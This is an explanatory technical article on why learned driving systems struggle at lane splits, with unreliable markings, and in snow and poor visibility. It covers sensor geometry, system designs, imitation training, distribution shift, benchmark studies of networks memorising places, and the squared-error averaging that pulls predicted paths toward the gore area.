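# Why learned driving systems fail at lane splits and merges, in snow and in poor visibility

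## How a learned driving system turns camera images into a path

A learned driving system uses neural networks trained on recorded driving for some or all of its perception and path planning. Carmakers sell such systems as driver assistance that a person must supervise, and a few companies run them in driverless taxis. In the late 1980s, before modern deep learning, a small network called ALVINN mapped images of a road to steering commands. In 2016, Nvidia's PilotNet did much the same with a larger network and recordings of human drivers. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from there to current systems, which plan a path through traffic instead of only copying a steering angle.

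Learned driving systems now handle ordinary roads with little trouble, but they have more difficulty with forks, worn lane markings, snow and fog. Each of these disrupts a different part of the computation that turns camera images into steering.

### From a camera frame to the steering wheel

A camera behind the windscreen sends the driving software a series of frames, each a grid of numbers giving the colour and brightness of every pixel. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) that the company's cars carry seven or eight cameras, each producing five-megapixel video. By his estimate, thirty seconds of this video comes to about two billion units of input, from which the network has to produce roughly two numbers, the next steering and the next acceleration.

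The first layers of the network turn pixels into features. A feature is a number that rises when some pattern is present in a patch of the image, such as an edge, a dash of white paint or a tail lamp. The network learns these patterns during training rather than having engineers choose them. A network can then use the features to label each pixel as road, paint or vehicle, draw boxes around objects and estimate how far away things are. Tesla's undated page *AI & Robotics* describes a design, older than the one Elluswamy described, that uses separate networks for each camera to do these jobs.

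Planning a path in a camera image is awkward because parallel lane lines converge and a distant kilometre of road takes up less space than a nearby metre. So the software builds a view of the road from above. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the camera views only make sense once you "project this out into a bird's eye view", according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020).

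The geometry of that projection explains a good deal about what goes wrong later. On a flat road, a point that appears $y$ pixels below the horizon lies at a distance

$$d = \frac{f h}{y}$$

where $h$ is the height of the camera and $f$ its focal length in pixels. With a camera 1.4 metres up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the road 50 metres ahead sits 28 pixels below the horizon, and the road 100 metres ahead sits 14 pixels below it. One pixel of error shifts the nearer point by about 2 metres and the farther one by about 7. A painted line 15 centimetres wide is a pixel and a half across at 100 metres, and the car will be there in a little over three seconds. Current networks learn the projection from data and pool several cameras and many frames, which helps, but they still start from those few pixels.

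In the view from above, the network draws the lane lines as curves and connects the lanes into a lane graph, which records which piece of lane leads into which. On a plain stretch of motorway, each piece leads into one other. At a lane split, one piece leads into two, and at a lane merge, two pieces lead into one. The gore area is a paved triangle between a through lane and a ramp, enclosed by painted lines, where nobody is meant to drive. Its asphalt looks the same to a camera as the lanes on either side.

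The software also places other vehicles in the same top-down picture, each with a position, heading and speed, and forecasts where they will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path for the car, usually as a string of points, that follows the route and stays clear of the other vehicles. Finally, the control stage converts the path into a steering angle. On a motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre, the front wheels of an ordinary car turn by less than a fifth of a degree.

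The system then repeats the whole computation on the next frame, several times a second or more. One bad frame does little harm because the next one corrects it. Errors are dangerous when the scene causes them in every frame until the car has passed it.

### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, so it is the only one of the three sensors that can distinguish a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from perspective, motion or overlapping views.

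Radar sends out radio waves and measures how long the echo takes, which gives an object's distance, and how far the echo's frequency has shifted, which gives the object's speed of approach. The waves pass through fog, rain and dust, but the resulting picture is coarse and does not show painted lines.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. The measurements are precise to the millimetre, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar works in the dark and can detect reflective paint, but fog and falling snow scatter its light much as they do the light reaching a camera.

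Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses all three. Ford's BlueCruise uses cameras and radar. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses cameras alone. Tesla began that change in mid-2021, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

### Three designs

The steps above can be separate pieces of software or parts of one network. In a modular system, engineers build perception, prediction and planning separately, and each module passes its result to the next in a fixed format. Mobileye, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, defends this approach in *Compound AI* (2025) and refines perception, planning and actuation as independent layers. An engineer can then test the lane detector by itself to find out whether a bad path began there.

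However, each hand-over discards information. If the lane detector rates one candidate line at 55 per cent and another at 45, but the format has room for only one, the planner receives a single line with no indication that the detector was unsure. Guan and colleagues add that training may optimise a perception module for a detection score that is only weakly related to driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists the spread of errors from module to module as one of the design's main weaknesses.

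An end-to-end policy removes the hand-overs by using one network to turn sensor data into a path or a steering command. Tesla uses this design, and so do Wayve and Waabi, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Elluswamy argues for end-to-end driving partly because uncertainty is hard to pass from perception to planning, and partly because driving takes judgement. His example is a car that crosses into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would struggle to write a rule for that trade-off, but a network can learn it from people who make it every day.

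Tesla's network can still output road boundaries or objects on request, but these are by-products. The same is true of openpilot, driver-assistance software that the company comma makes for owners to add to existing cars. Its models have steered without reference to lane lines since 2021. According to the release post *openpilot 0.11*, a network predicts lane lines and road edges only for visualization. Clear lane lines on the screen are therefore weak evidence of what the system is using to steer.

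The third design adds a stored HD map, a detailed record of lanes, markings and signs that the vehicle compares with what it senses. Waymo uses the map as one more input alongside the sensors and finds it especially useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. At a fork, the map gives the car the lane graph before the fork comes into view. However, the map can be wrong if the road has changed since the map was last updated.

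These designs overlap more than their makers' publicity suggests. Mobileye's modular system also has a map, which the company crowdsources. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three large parts. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data, another is a vision-language model for unusual scenes, and the third is a decoder that turns the output of both into predictions, maps and trajectories. Training uses errors in the final output to adjust all three parts. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" is strictly a way of training, which a modular system can also use. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites this as a reason to think the contrast between end-to-end and modular systems is overrated.

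The systems still differ in what engineers can check while the car is moving. Waymo's system outputs objects and the road graph explicitly, and a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo published no comparative figures with that statement, and Axios noted that the standard Waymo recommends favours the company with the longest head start. Tesla's preference for cameras and a single network also suits its own position, since it already has millions of camera-equipped cars on the road.

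### Training by imitation

Most of these networks learn to drive, at least at first, by imitation. The raw material is recordings of people driving. Each example pairs what the sensors recorded at one moment with the path the human driver took over the next few seconds. The network proposes a path, the training program measures how far it lies from the human one, and an algorithm nudges the network's internal weights in the direction that shrinks the gap. In its simplest form the quantity to minimise is

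$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{p}_t(x_i, c_i; \theta) - p_{i,t} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the sensor data from the $i$-th of $N$ recorded scenes, $c_i$ is the route instruction, $p_{i,t}$ is the human-driven car's position $t$ steps later, $\hat{p}_t$ is the network's prediction of that position, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Researchers added the route instruction because the same view of a junction may require a left or right turn, depending on where the car is going.

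Anything in the picture that helps predict the human driver's path lowers the error, whether it is the lane markings, the crash barrier or the car in front. The formula has no term for lanes or traffic rules.

A scene is in-distribution to the degree that it resembles the scenes the network trained on, and out-of-distribution to the degree that it doesn't. Distribution shift is a difference between the overall mix of scenes in training and the mix the system encounters in use, as when a system trained mostly in California is used in Minnesota in January.

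A policy's own errors can also cause a shift away from its training data. If it steers slightly too far left, the next frame shows the road from slightly off-centre, a view that competent drivers seldom record. The next output is then a little worse, and the car drifts further from anything in the training data. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. One early remedy, used in the research system ChauffeurNet, was to add artificially displaced positions to the training data so that the network had examples of recovery. Comma now disturbs its policy's steering and braking during simulated training for the same reason.

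Because errors compound, closed-loop tests are more trustworthy than open-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the network processes a recorded drive, and its proposed path counts as good if it lies close to the human driver's. The proposal never moves the car, so small errors cannot build up. In a closed-loop test, the system's own steering determines what it sees next, either in a simulator or on a real road. Elluswamy warned that open-loop results "might look amazing" and still be a poor guide to how the car drives, and Guan and colleagues make the same criticism of scores that only measure distance from a recorded path. Waymo and Tesla both rely heavily on closed-loop simulation. Waymo also uses it for reinforcement learning, in which the system practises in the simulator and a program rewards or penalises the result.

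### Who is supposed to catch the error

Every system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and speeds its maker designed it for. The explainer *Driving Automation Definitions* gives freeway traffic jams as one example and a particular neighbourhood in good weather as another. WardsAuto reports that Ford limits BlueCruise to 130,000 miles of divided highway in North America. This limit excludes many difficult scenes, but the designated highways still have exits, roadworks and sunsets.

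Within the domain, driver assistance and driverless operation differ mainly in who has to notice a mistake. With driver assistance, it is the person in the driver's seat. SAE (2022), the engineering body whose levels of automation most of the industry uses, tells that person "you are driving" whenever the feature is on, even with hands off the wheel. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that duty, so the system must either handle the situation or detect that it cannot and stop safely. Tesla's FSD is driver assistance in customers' cars, but Elluswamy said in early 2026 that the company's taxis in Austin, which run on the same kind of network, were operating with no safety driver.

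The same error can therefore end in a tug on the wheel or in a crash. At 110 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves a car sideways at about half a metre per second. A typical car centred in a motorway lane has about 90 centimetres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in less than two seconds. An alert driver can correct that, but one who is reading a message probably will not.

People do stop watching. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes in which Fords running BlueCruise struck stationary vehicles at highway speed. Its *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) also lists alcohol among the safety issues. NHTSA raised a similar concern about nine FSD crashes in reduced visibility. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID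 EA26002-01* (2026), the agency wrote that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that it was up to them to intervene.

When a supervising driver corrects a bad path in time to avoid a crash, the software's error doesn't appear in crash reports. Crash counts for driver assistance therefore measure the software and the driver together.

Four conditions cause the most trouble for this chain of steps. At lane splits and merges, the hard part is building the lane graph and choosing a path, even though the cameras may be working perfectly. Unreliable markings, whether worn, missing or left over from an old layout, cause errors in the lane lines used to build the graph. Snow on the road can hide lines and kerbs completely. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface because each calls for different driving. Obstructed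 vision, from fog, glare, falling snow or a dirty lens, degrades the image before the network computes any features.

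## Why performance depends on how closely a scene resembles the training data

Imitation training lowers a network's average error over the scenes in its recordings, but a passenger experiences the average error over the scenes the car meets on the road. The two averages stay close when the road scenes resemble the recorded ones, but nothing in the training procedure keeps them close when the scenes differ.

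### Two averages

Let $x$ stand for everything the sensors record at one moment and $h(x)$ for the path that the network $h$ proposes. The loss $\ell$ measures how far that path lies from the right one. Researchers call the training scenes the source and the scenes on the road the target. Scene $x$ has frequency $p_S(x)$ in the source and $p_T(x)$ in the target, and the right paths are $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$. The expected errors are then

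$$R_S(h) = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\ell\big(h(x), f_S(x)\big), \qquad R_T(h) = \sum_x p_T(x)\,\ell\big(h(x), f_T(x)\big)$$

Each scene counts towards the training error $R_S$ in proportion to its frequency in the recordings. Where $p_S(x) = 0$, the network's output adds nothing to $R_S$ however bad it is, so training never corrects it. The network still outputs a path for such a scene, using weights that training adjusted for other scenes. Suppose a twentieth of the frames on a winter road show snow-covered lanes and the recordings contain none. The network could then have zero training error and still output a wrong path in every one of those frames.

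No two camera frames are identical, so a driving network is useful only if it can handle scenes that differ from its training data. Networks usually can, to the extent that the new scenes share features with the old ones, but only experiments can establish how much a scene can differ before performance drops.

An average can also look good while a rare kind of scene goes badly. Take an invented example in which lane splits make up 1 per cent of frames and the network errs on 20 per cent of them, while it errs on only 0.1 per cent of everything else. The overall error is

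$$0.01 \times 20\% + 0.99 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.3\%$$

The network is right 99.7 per cent of the time, but if its errors at a split last through every frame of it, the car fails at one split in five. Halving the error on ordinary frames would improve the average by about as much as cutting the error at splits from 20 to 15 per cent, so a team that tracks only the average has no reason to work on splits first. A small test may miss the problem, since there is about one chance in nine that the car gets through ten splits without failing.

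### Three ways for the road to differ

If the car in the same example moves to a city with many interchanges, where splits make up 10 per cent of frames, the overall error rises to about 2.1 per cent. This is seven times the old figure, although the network has not changed. The kinds of scene are the same as in training, but their proportions differ. If engineers know the new proportions, they can correct for this by weighting each training scene by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which turns the source average into the target average.

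That correction fails for inputs that never occurred in training, because calculating their weight requires dividing by zero. For example, reweighting dry-road recordings cannot produce a snowy scene. The remedy is to record or simulate the missing scenes, or to give the network features that also work in them.

A third kind of difference is harder to notice because the input looks familiar but the correct response has changed. On an empty two-way road, cars should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore. After roadworks, an old line may remain visible beside the new one, and following the old line is now a mistake. Training on more recordings from before the roadworks only reinforces that mistake.

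Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift if the correct answer for each input stays the same. This covers both changes in how often inputs appear and inputs that were absent from the training data. A change in the correct answers is called posterior drift. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound on target error that adds a separate term for each, so a large value of either can make the guarantee useless.

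### What the theory guarantees

A more widely used bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a patch of asphalt belongs to the car's own lane. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the share of wrong answers on source and target. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

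$D_S$ and $D_T$ are the distributions of source and target scenes, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all classifiers that training could have produced. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of source scenes and some fraction of target scenes. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

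The error of a classifier $h$ on the road is at most its error on training scenes, plus a penalty for how much the two kinds of scene differ, plus the combined error of $h^*$, the classifier with the lowest total error on both. On the road, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the road exceeds their rate on training scenes by at most half the divergence. On training scenes, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

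Engineers can estimate the divergence without knowing the right answers for any image. They train a second classifier to tell training images from road images, and the better it succeeds, the larger the divergence. But at the largest possible value, 2, the bound allows any error up to 100 per cent. The divergence can easily reach 2 for large neural networks, because two of them may agree on every dry road and disagree on every snowy one, and recordings from dry roads would not reveal the difference.

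Measuring $\lambda$ also requires correct answers from the target. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume $\lambda$ is small, and warns against ignoring it. When the correct answers for the same inputs differ between source and target, $\lambda$ is large. Ben-David and colleagues point out that we then cannot expect to find a good target classifier by training only on the source.

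Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no training method can reliably get around these terms without correct answers from the target. One of their examples places twelve evenly spaced points on a line, alternating between source and target. Every source point has the answer 0 and every target point the answer 1. The classifier may only choose a cut-off, giving 1 to everything below it and 0 to the rest. A cut-off can classify either set perfectly on its own, and no point ever changes its answer. Because the two sets alternate, the divergence between them is small, and it shrinks further as one adds points. Yet any cut-off that is perfect on the source gets at least five of the six target points wrong. The paper also shows that reweighting the source can help in one task and do serious harm in another that looks identical in the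 training data.

For driving, this makes recordings from difficult places far more useful than images alone. A recording of a competent person driving through snow includes the path that person took, which gives the system an answer to learn from. But the bound covers only the average error over single inputs. It doesn't limit the error at splits in particular, or how much small steering errors compound once the car acts on its own output.

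### Shortcuts

A network relies on a shortcut when it uses a cue that accompanies the right answer in training without being the reason for it. Suppose that most recordings come from the right-hand lane of a motorway with a continuous line along its right edge. For thousands of kilometres, keeping a fixed distance from that line gives the same path as following the lane to the destination. Both rules have the same training error, so the training program has no ground for preferring the correct one. At an exit the edge line bends away along the ramp, and a network that used it as a guide goes with it. (A fork can also lead a network to average the two branches, which is a separate fault.)

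The shortcuts have sometimes earned high scores in published driving tests. Planners with no camera input did well on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, when researchers scored them by distance from the human driver's path. The car's speed and navigation command were nearly enough, because so many of the scenes involved driving straight. NAVSIM, a later benchmark, leaves out the easiest scenes and uses different scoring. A planner proposes a path for the next four seconds and receives up to 100 points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably.

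Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how much of a NAVSIM score depends on the traffic in front of the car. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a leading planner, with image features that the system had stored on earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features could show the layout of the road and how busy it usually was, but not where the other cars were at that moment or whether the light was red.

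DrivoR scored 93.7 with cameras, 91.1 with only the stored features and the car's own motion, 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features, and 86.6 with an HD map in their place. The planner without cameras drove more cautiously, especially where traffic was usually dense. It also benefited from the car's recorded speed and acceleration at the start of each test, which often showed that the human driver had already begun to brake.

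Stored features worked much less well over longer distances. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation with staged conflicts between vehicles, the version with stored features completed 9.5 per cent of routes successfully, against 30.5 per cent with cameras. In another simulator, Löwens and colleagues inserted extra vehicles into real scenes, and the version with stored features scored 28.1, against 53.8 with cameras. Learned behaviour that suits the usual traffic at a junction can get a car through four seconds of a recorded scene, but it doesn't help the car respond to a vehicle that isn't usually there.

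### Places the network already knows

The clearest measurements of shortcut learning concern recognisable places. They come from online mapping, in which a system draws the lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from current sensor data, without a stored map. Researchers usually score it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both how many of the elements the system finds and how accurately it places them. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the real one is below a threshold, and researchers average the score over thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

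By late 2023, the best networks scored above 70 on nuScenes, a dataset of a thousand drives covering only about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore. Its training, validation and test sets were divided by time, to suit research on detecting vehicles. Vehicles move between drives but roads do not, so the same road can appear in both the training and test sets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that 85 per cent of the test scenes in nuScenes lay within 5 metres of a training scene. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, the figure was 42 per cent.

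A network could therefore score well by recognising a building or a road sign and reproducing the lane lines it had learned for that spot. One network drew a side road that none of its cameras could capture, and continued a lane line behind trucks and barriers that blocked the view. It worked from single frames, so it could not have picked up these details from earlier frames of the same drive.

To remove the overlap, Lilja and colleagues divided each city into regions by hand and assigned each region to only one set. They kept the mix of neighbourhoods and road elements similar across the sets, and for nuScenes also checked the balance of weather and time of day. Only about 1 per cent of nuScenes test scenes remained within 5 metres of a training scene, and none in Argoverse 2. They then retrained and retested existing networks. The score of MapTRv2, the best camera-only network on nuScenes,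 fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on that dataset, but only from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Adding lidar did not prevent the drop.

The team also tested whether more data helps without more variety. They trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, with about the same number of training steps. Its score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the original data split, but by no more than 0.7 points when the training and test regions were separate. The extra frames helped the network memorize the streets it was trained on but taught it almost nothing about others.

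### Why the larger dataset suffered less

The smaller drop on Argoverse 2 is consistent with the idea that variety in the training data helps. The dataset covers about 17 square kilometres, more than three times the area of nuScenes, and has about four times as many training scenes. When a network is trained on more kinds of junction, memorising each one helps it less, and a new junction is more likely to resemble one in the training data.

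However, the datasets differ in other ways. Argoverse 2 had less overlap between its training and test streets than nuScenes, so its original score was less inflated. Its cars have a different camera arrangement. Traffic drives on the right in all its cities, while nuScenes includes one city where it drives on the right and one where it drives on the left. A test street in a new location can still have much the same layout as a training street.

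Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, tested whether accuracy depends on how familiar a scene's layout is. For each validation scene, they found the training scene with the most similar arrangement of lines and measured how much the two differed. On nuScenes, MapTRv2's accuracy was more closely related to layout similarity than to distance from the nearest training scene (correlations of 0.57 and 0.38). Memorising places also had a separate effect. Among scenes with equally familiar layouts, the network's typical error was about 25 per cent larger at those far from the training scenes than at those nearby. On Argoverse 2 the difference was 7 per cent.

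By the same measure, the separate test regions of Argoverse 2 resembled their training regions more closely than those of nuScenes did. Hubbertz and colleagues therefore divided both datasets again to make the test layouts as unlike the training layouts as possible. MapTRv2's score on Argoverse 2 dropped to 34.1, compared with 49.5 on the separate regions and 64.0 on the original division. On nuScenes it scored 28.4, so Argoverse 2's lead shrank from about 25 points to 6.

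That result needs careful interpretation because the new Argoverse 2 test was also the harder of the two by the team's own measure. Even so, the lines the network found there were placed more accurately than those it found on nuScenes. The smaller drop is probably due partly to variety in the training data and partly to familiar layouts in the test regions, but the studies do not report how much each contributed.

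### Scores since then

Mapping networks have improved since 2023, but they still score much lower in new places than in known ones. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a network that scores 77.7 on the original nuScenes division and 35.3 on the separate regions drawn by Lilja and colleagues. On the same validation scenes, MapTRv2 scores 61.5 and 26.7. The newer network scores higher on both, but it keeps about the same fraction of its score on new streets, 45 per cent against MapTRv2's 43.

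Aerial images help more, because they show a road's layout even where the car has no stored record of it. The network in *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which combines them with the car's cameras, scores 84.4 on the original division of the data and 54.7 when the training and validation regions are separate. It scores 54.0 on the few hundred scenes in the original validation set that lie outside the area of the training drives. The similarity of the two lower scores suggests that the drop of about 30 points comes from unfamiliar places rather than an accident of the new division.

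| Network | Dataset | Overlapping places (mAP) | Separate places (mAP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | Lilja and colleagues |
| MapTRv2 | Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | Lilja and colleagues |
| MapLightning | nuScenes | 77.7 | 35.3 | Zheng and colleagues |
| MapLightning | Argoverse 2 | 78.0 | 63.3 | Zheng and colleagues |
| AerialFusionMapNet | nuScenes | 84.4 | 54.7 | *AerialFusionMapNet* |

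The MapTRv2 figures are test scores and the others are validation scores, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

Scores also depend on which separate regions are chosen. On another geographic division of nuScenes, MapLightning reaches 45.8. *D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on that division and reports scores from 18.0 to 44.8. The paper's own network scores highest, using a simple map of the lines vehicles drive along. It scores 37.8 without that map at test time.

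The same study found another kind of shortcut, copying from the map. A network that received a full HD map during training and testing scored 80.7, but its score fell to 38.4 without the map. The map already contains the lines that the network is supposed to predict, so copying them is the easiest solution. Copying did not make the network worse at reading camera images than the one with the simple map, but the score of 80.7 did not show that it could read them well.

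*Polymap* (2025) observed that most mapping methods still used the overlapping test. The network in *ReSMap* (2026), which uses satellite images, scores 84.9 on it, but the paper warns that the overlap between training and test locations may overstate performance on new roads. The KITScenes dataset, described in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), has a stricter split. Its training scenes are at least 40 metres from validation scenes and 50 metres from test scenes, and the test maps are withheld so that nobody can train on them.

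### From maps to driving

A poor map does not always lead to a poor path, so mapping scores alone don't show how much this matters for driving. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) measured the effect on planners. In NAVSIM, 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The team split the data again, this time into separate regions, and trained each planner once on the old training set and once on the new one. They then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The old training set often included other drives through the same places, but the new one did not.

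Three planners that use cameras, one of which also uses lidar, lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points out of 100 when their training data included no drives through the test locations. A planner with no sensors, which cannot recognise a location, lost 1.5 points. This smaller loss roughly indicates how much the change in training data matters apart from memory of the locations.

The six-point loss came mostly from scenes that scored zero. For DiffusionDrive, the planner with the largest drop, the share of such scenes rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent, while the average score over the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Leaving the road by half a metre or more accounted for almost half of the planner's loss.

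The pattern of the losses suggests that the planner had memorised places. Where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points. Elsewhere they differed by 0.7, which is within the margin of error. The old training set had improved the planner's driving at particular places but not in general. Poh and colleagues also found that the version with earlier drives drew parts of the road that the sensors could not observe almost as accurately as the visible parts, while the other version did noticeably worse on the unobserved parts.

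Both versions of DiffusionDrive had learned to draw a map as well as plan a path, so learning to draw the map might have caused the memorising. When the team removed that task and trained again, the gap stayed at about 5.5 points, so imitating human paths was enough to make the network memorise places.

On nuScenes, the effects on planning were larger. When the training and test regions were separate, the SparseDrive planner's mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, and its collision rate rose from 0.08 to 0.79 per cent of planned paths. The test was open-loop, so the collision rate describes planned paths, not actual crashes.

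Löwens and colleagues, by contrast, had judged memorised locations an unlikely explanation for good planning. When they trained DrivoR without scenes from Pittsburgh and tested it there, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. Their test used a version of NAVSIM that adds artificially rendered views from shifted positions. Poh and colleagues also left Pittsburgh out of the training data but tested on ordinary recorded scenes, where two other planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities.

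The two experiments used different planners and different scoring, so both results can be right. For recorded scenes, the later study is more convincing because it compares versions of the same planner on identical scenes and finds that performance drops where we would expect if the planner relied on memory. Whether memory also raises scores on rendered views is still unknown.

These drops are not estimates for cars on sale, because the datasets cover only a few cities and commercial fleets record far more roads. A driverless taxi that works in one city can also legitimately use knowledge of its streets. Waymo supplies that knowledge as a stored map, which engineers can inspect and update. Knowledge stored in a network's weights is harder to check, and it can override what the cameras currently show. At one junction in the tests by Poh and colleagues, the planners that had not trained on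 earlier drives there marked a surface as drivable, based on the camera images. The versions that had trained on such drives left it out, as the dataset's labels did.

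## Lane splits and merges: when the same view has two right answers

A learned driving system can fail at a fork even in daylight, with fresh paint, on a road that appears many times in its training data. Some of the recorded drivers went left and others went right, though the view just before the fork was the same. Imitation training assumes that the sensor data determine the correct path. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* that this assumption fails at a junction, because the driver's choice also depends on the destination, which cameras don't record.

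Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, had already encountered this problem. Codevilla and colleagues quote his remark that the network could output two very different directions at a fork, and that the result was "often an oscillation in the dictated travel direction". PilotNet avoided the problem by only following lanes and roads, while the human driver took over to change lanes or turn onto another road.

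### Why squared error aims between the branches

Take the car's sideways position a few seconds ahead, measured from the midpoint between the two branches. The centre of the left branch is at −3 metres and the centre of the right branch at +3. A fraction $q$ of the recorded drivers went right. If the network predicts position $z$, its average squared error is

$$J(z) = q(z-3)^2 + (1-q)(z+3)^2$$

Setting the derivative, $2z + 6 - 12q$, to zero gives

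$$z = 6q - 3 = q\cdot 3 + (1-q)\cdot(-3)$$

which is the average of the recorded positions. The same is true of any mix of paths. For a random position $Y$, the expected squared error is $(z-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and only the first term depends on the prediction.

If half the drivers take each branch, the network predicts 0 metres, which is inside the gore area. If 80 per cent go right, it predicts 1.8 metres, which is 1.2 metres short of the centre of the right-hand lane. A typical car has 90 centimetres to spare on each side, so it would be 30 centimetres over the line.

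More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise. The fault doesn't show up in the training error either. With an even split, aiming at the gore area has an average squared error of 9, while correctly taking the right-hand branch every time has an error of 18. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) divides the error left after predicting the average into variation among people who made the same choice and variation between choices such as "go left" and "go right". In this example, all of it comes from the difference between choices.

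Real scenes usually contain some clue to the driver's intention. A car already in the exit lane will probably exit, which pushes $q$ close to 1. The ambiguity is greatest where a single lane divides and drivers don't signal their choice until late. Averaging is only one way a car can end up in a gore area. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the barrier at the end of one in Mountain View, California, where the lane markings were worn.

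### Absolute error and multiple candidate paths

One remedy is to train on absolute error instead of squared error. Between the two lane centres, the average absolute error is

$$J_1(z) = q\,|z-3| + (1-q)\,|z+3| = 3 - (2q-1)\,z$$

With 80 per cent of drivers going right, the average absolute error is lowest at $z = 3$, the centre of the right-hand lane. The network now predicts the more popular branch instead of a compromise, even for passengers who want the other one. With an even split, the average error is 3 metres at every position from one lane centre to the other, so training does not favour either lane over the gore area. Close to an even split, a small change in the image can move the prediction by 6 metres.

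A network can instead output several candidate paths, each with a probability. The obvious way to train it is to minimise the sum of the candidates' errors, each weighted by its probability. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) tried such a loss for forecasting the paths of vehicles and found that the candidates became nearly identical, a problem called mode collapse. The loss compares every candidate with each recorded path, so training moves them all towards the same compromise.

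The paper's solution was to adjust only the candidate closest to the recorded path. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) writes out a mixture-of-experts loss of this type. With $K$ candidates, where $\hat{p}^{\,k}_t$ is the position of candidate $k$ at step $t$, $\pi_k$ its probability and $p_t$ the recorded position, the loss is

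$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{p}^{\,k^*}_t - p_t \right\rVert - \alpha \log \pi_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{p}^{\,k}_t - p_t \right\rVert$$

The sum moves the closest candidate, $k^*$, towards the recorded path. The logarithm raises that candidate's probability and lowers the others', and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, the loss is lowest when one candidate is at −3 metres, another is at +3 metres, and their probabilities equal the shares of drivers who took each branch.

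Training does not always move the two candidates onto separate branches. If one starts at 0 metres and the other at 10, the one at 0 is closer to both branches. It receives all the corrections to position and can stay between the branches, while the other never moves.

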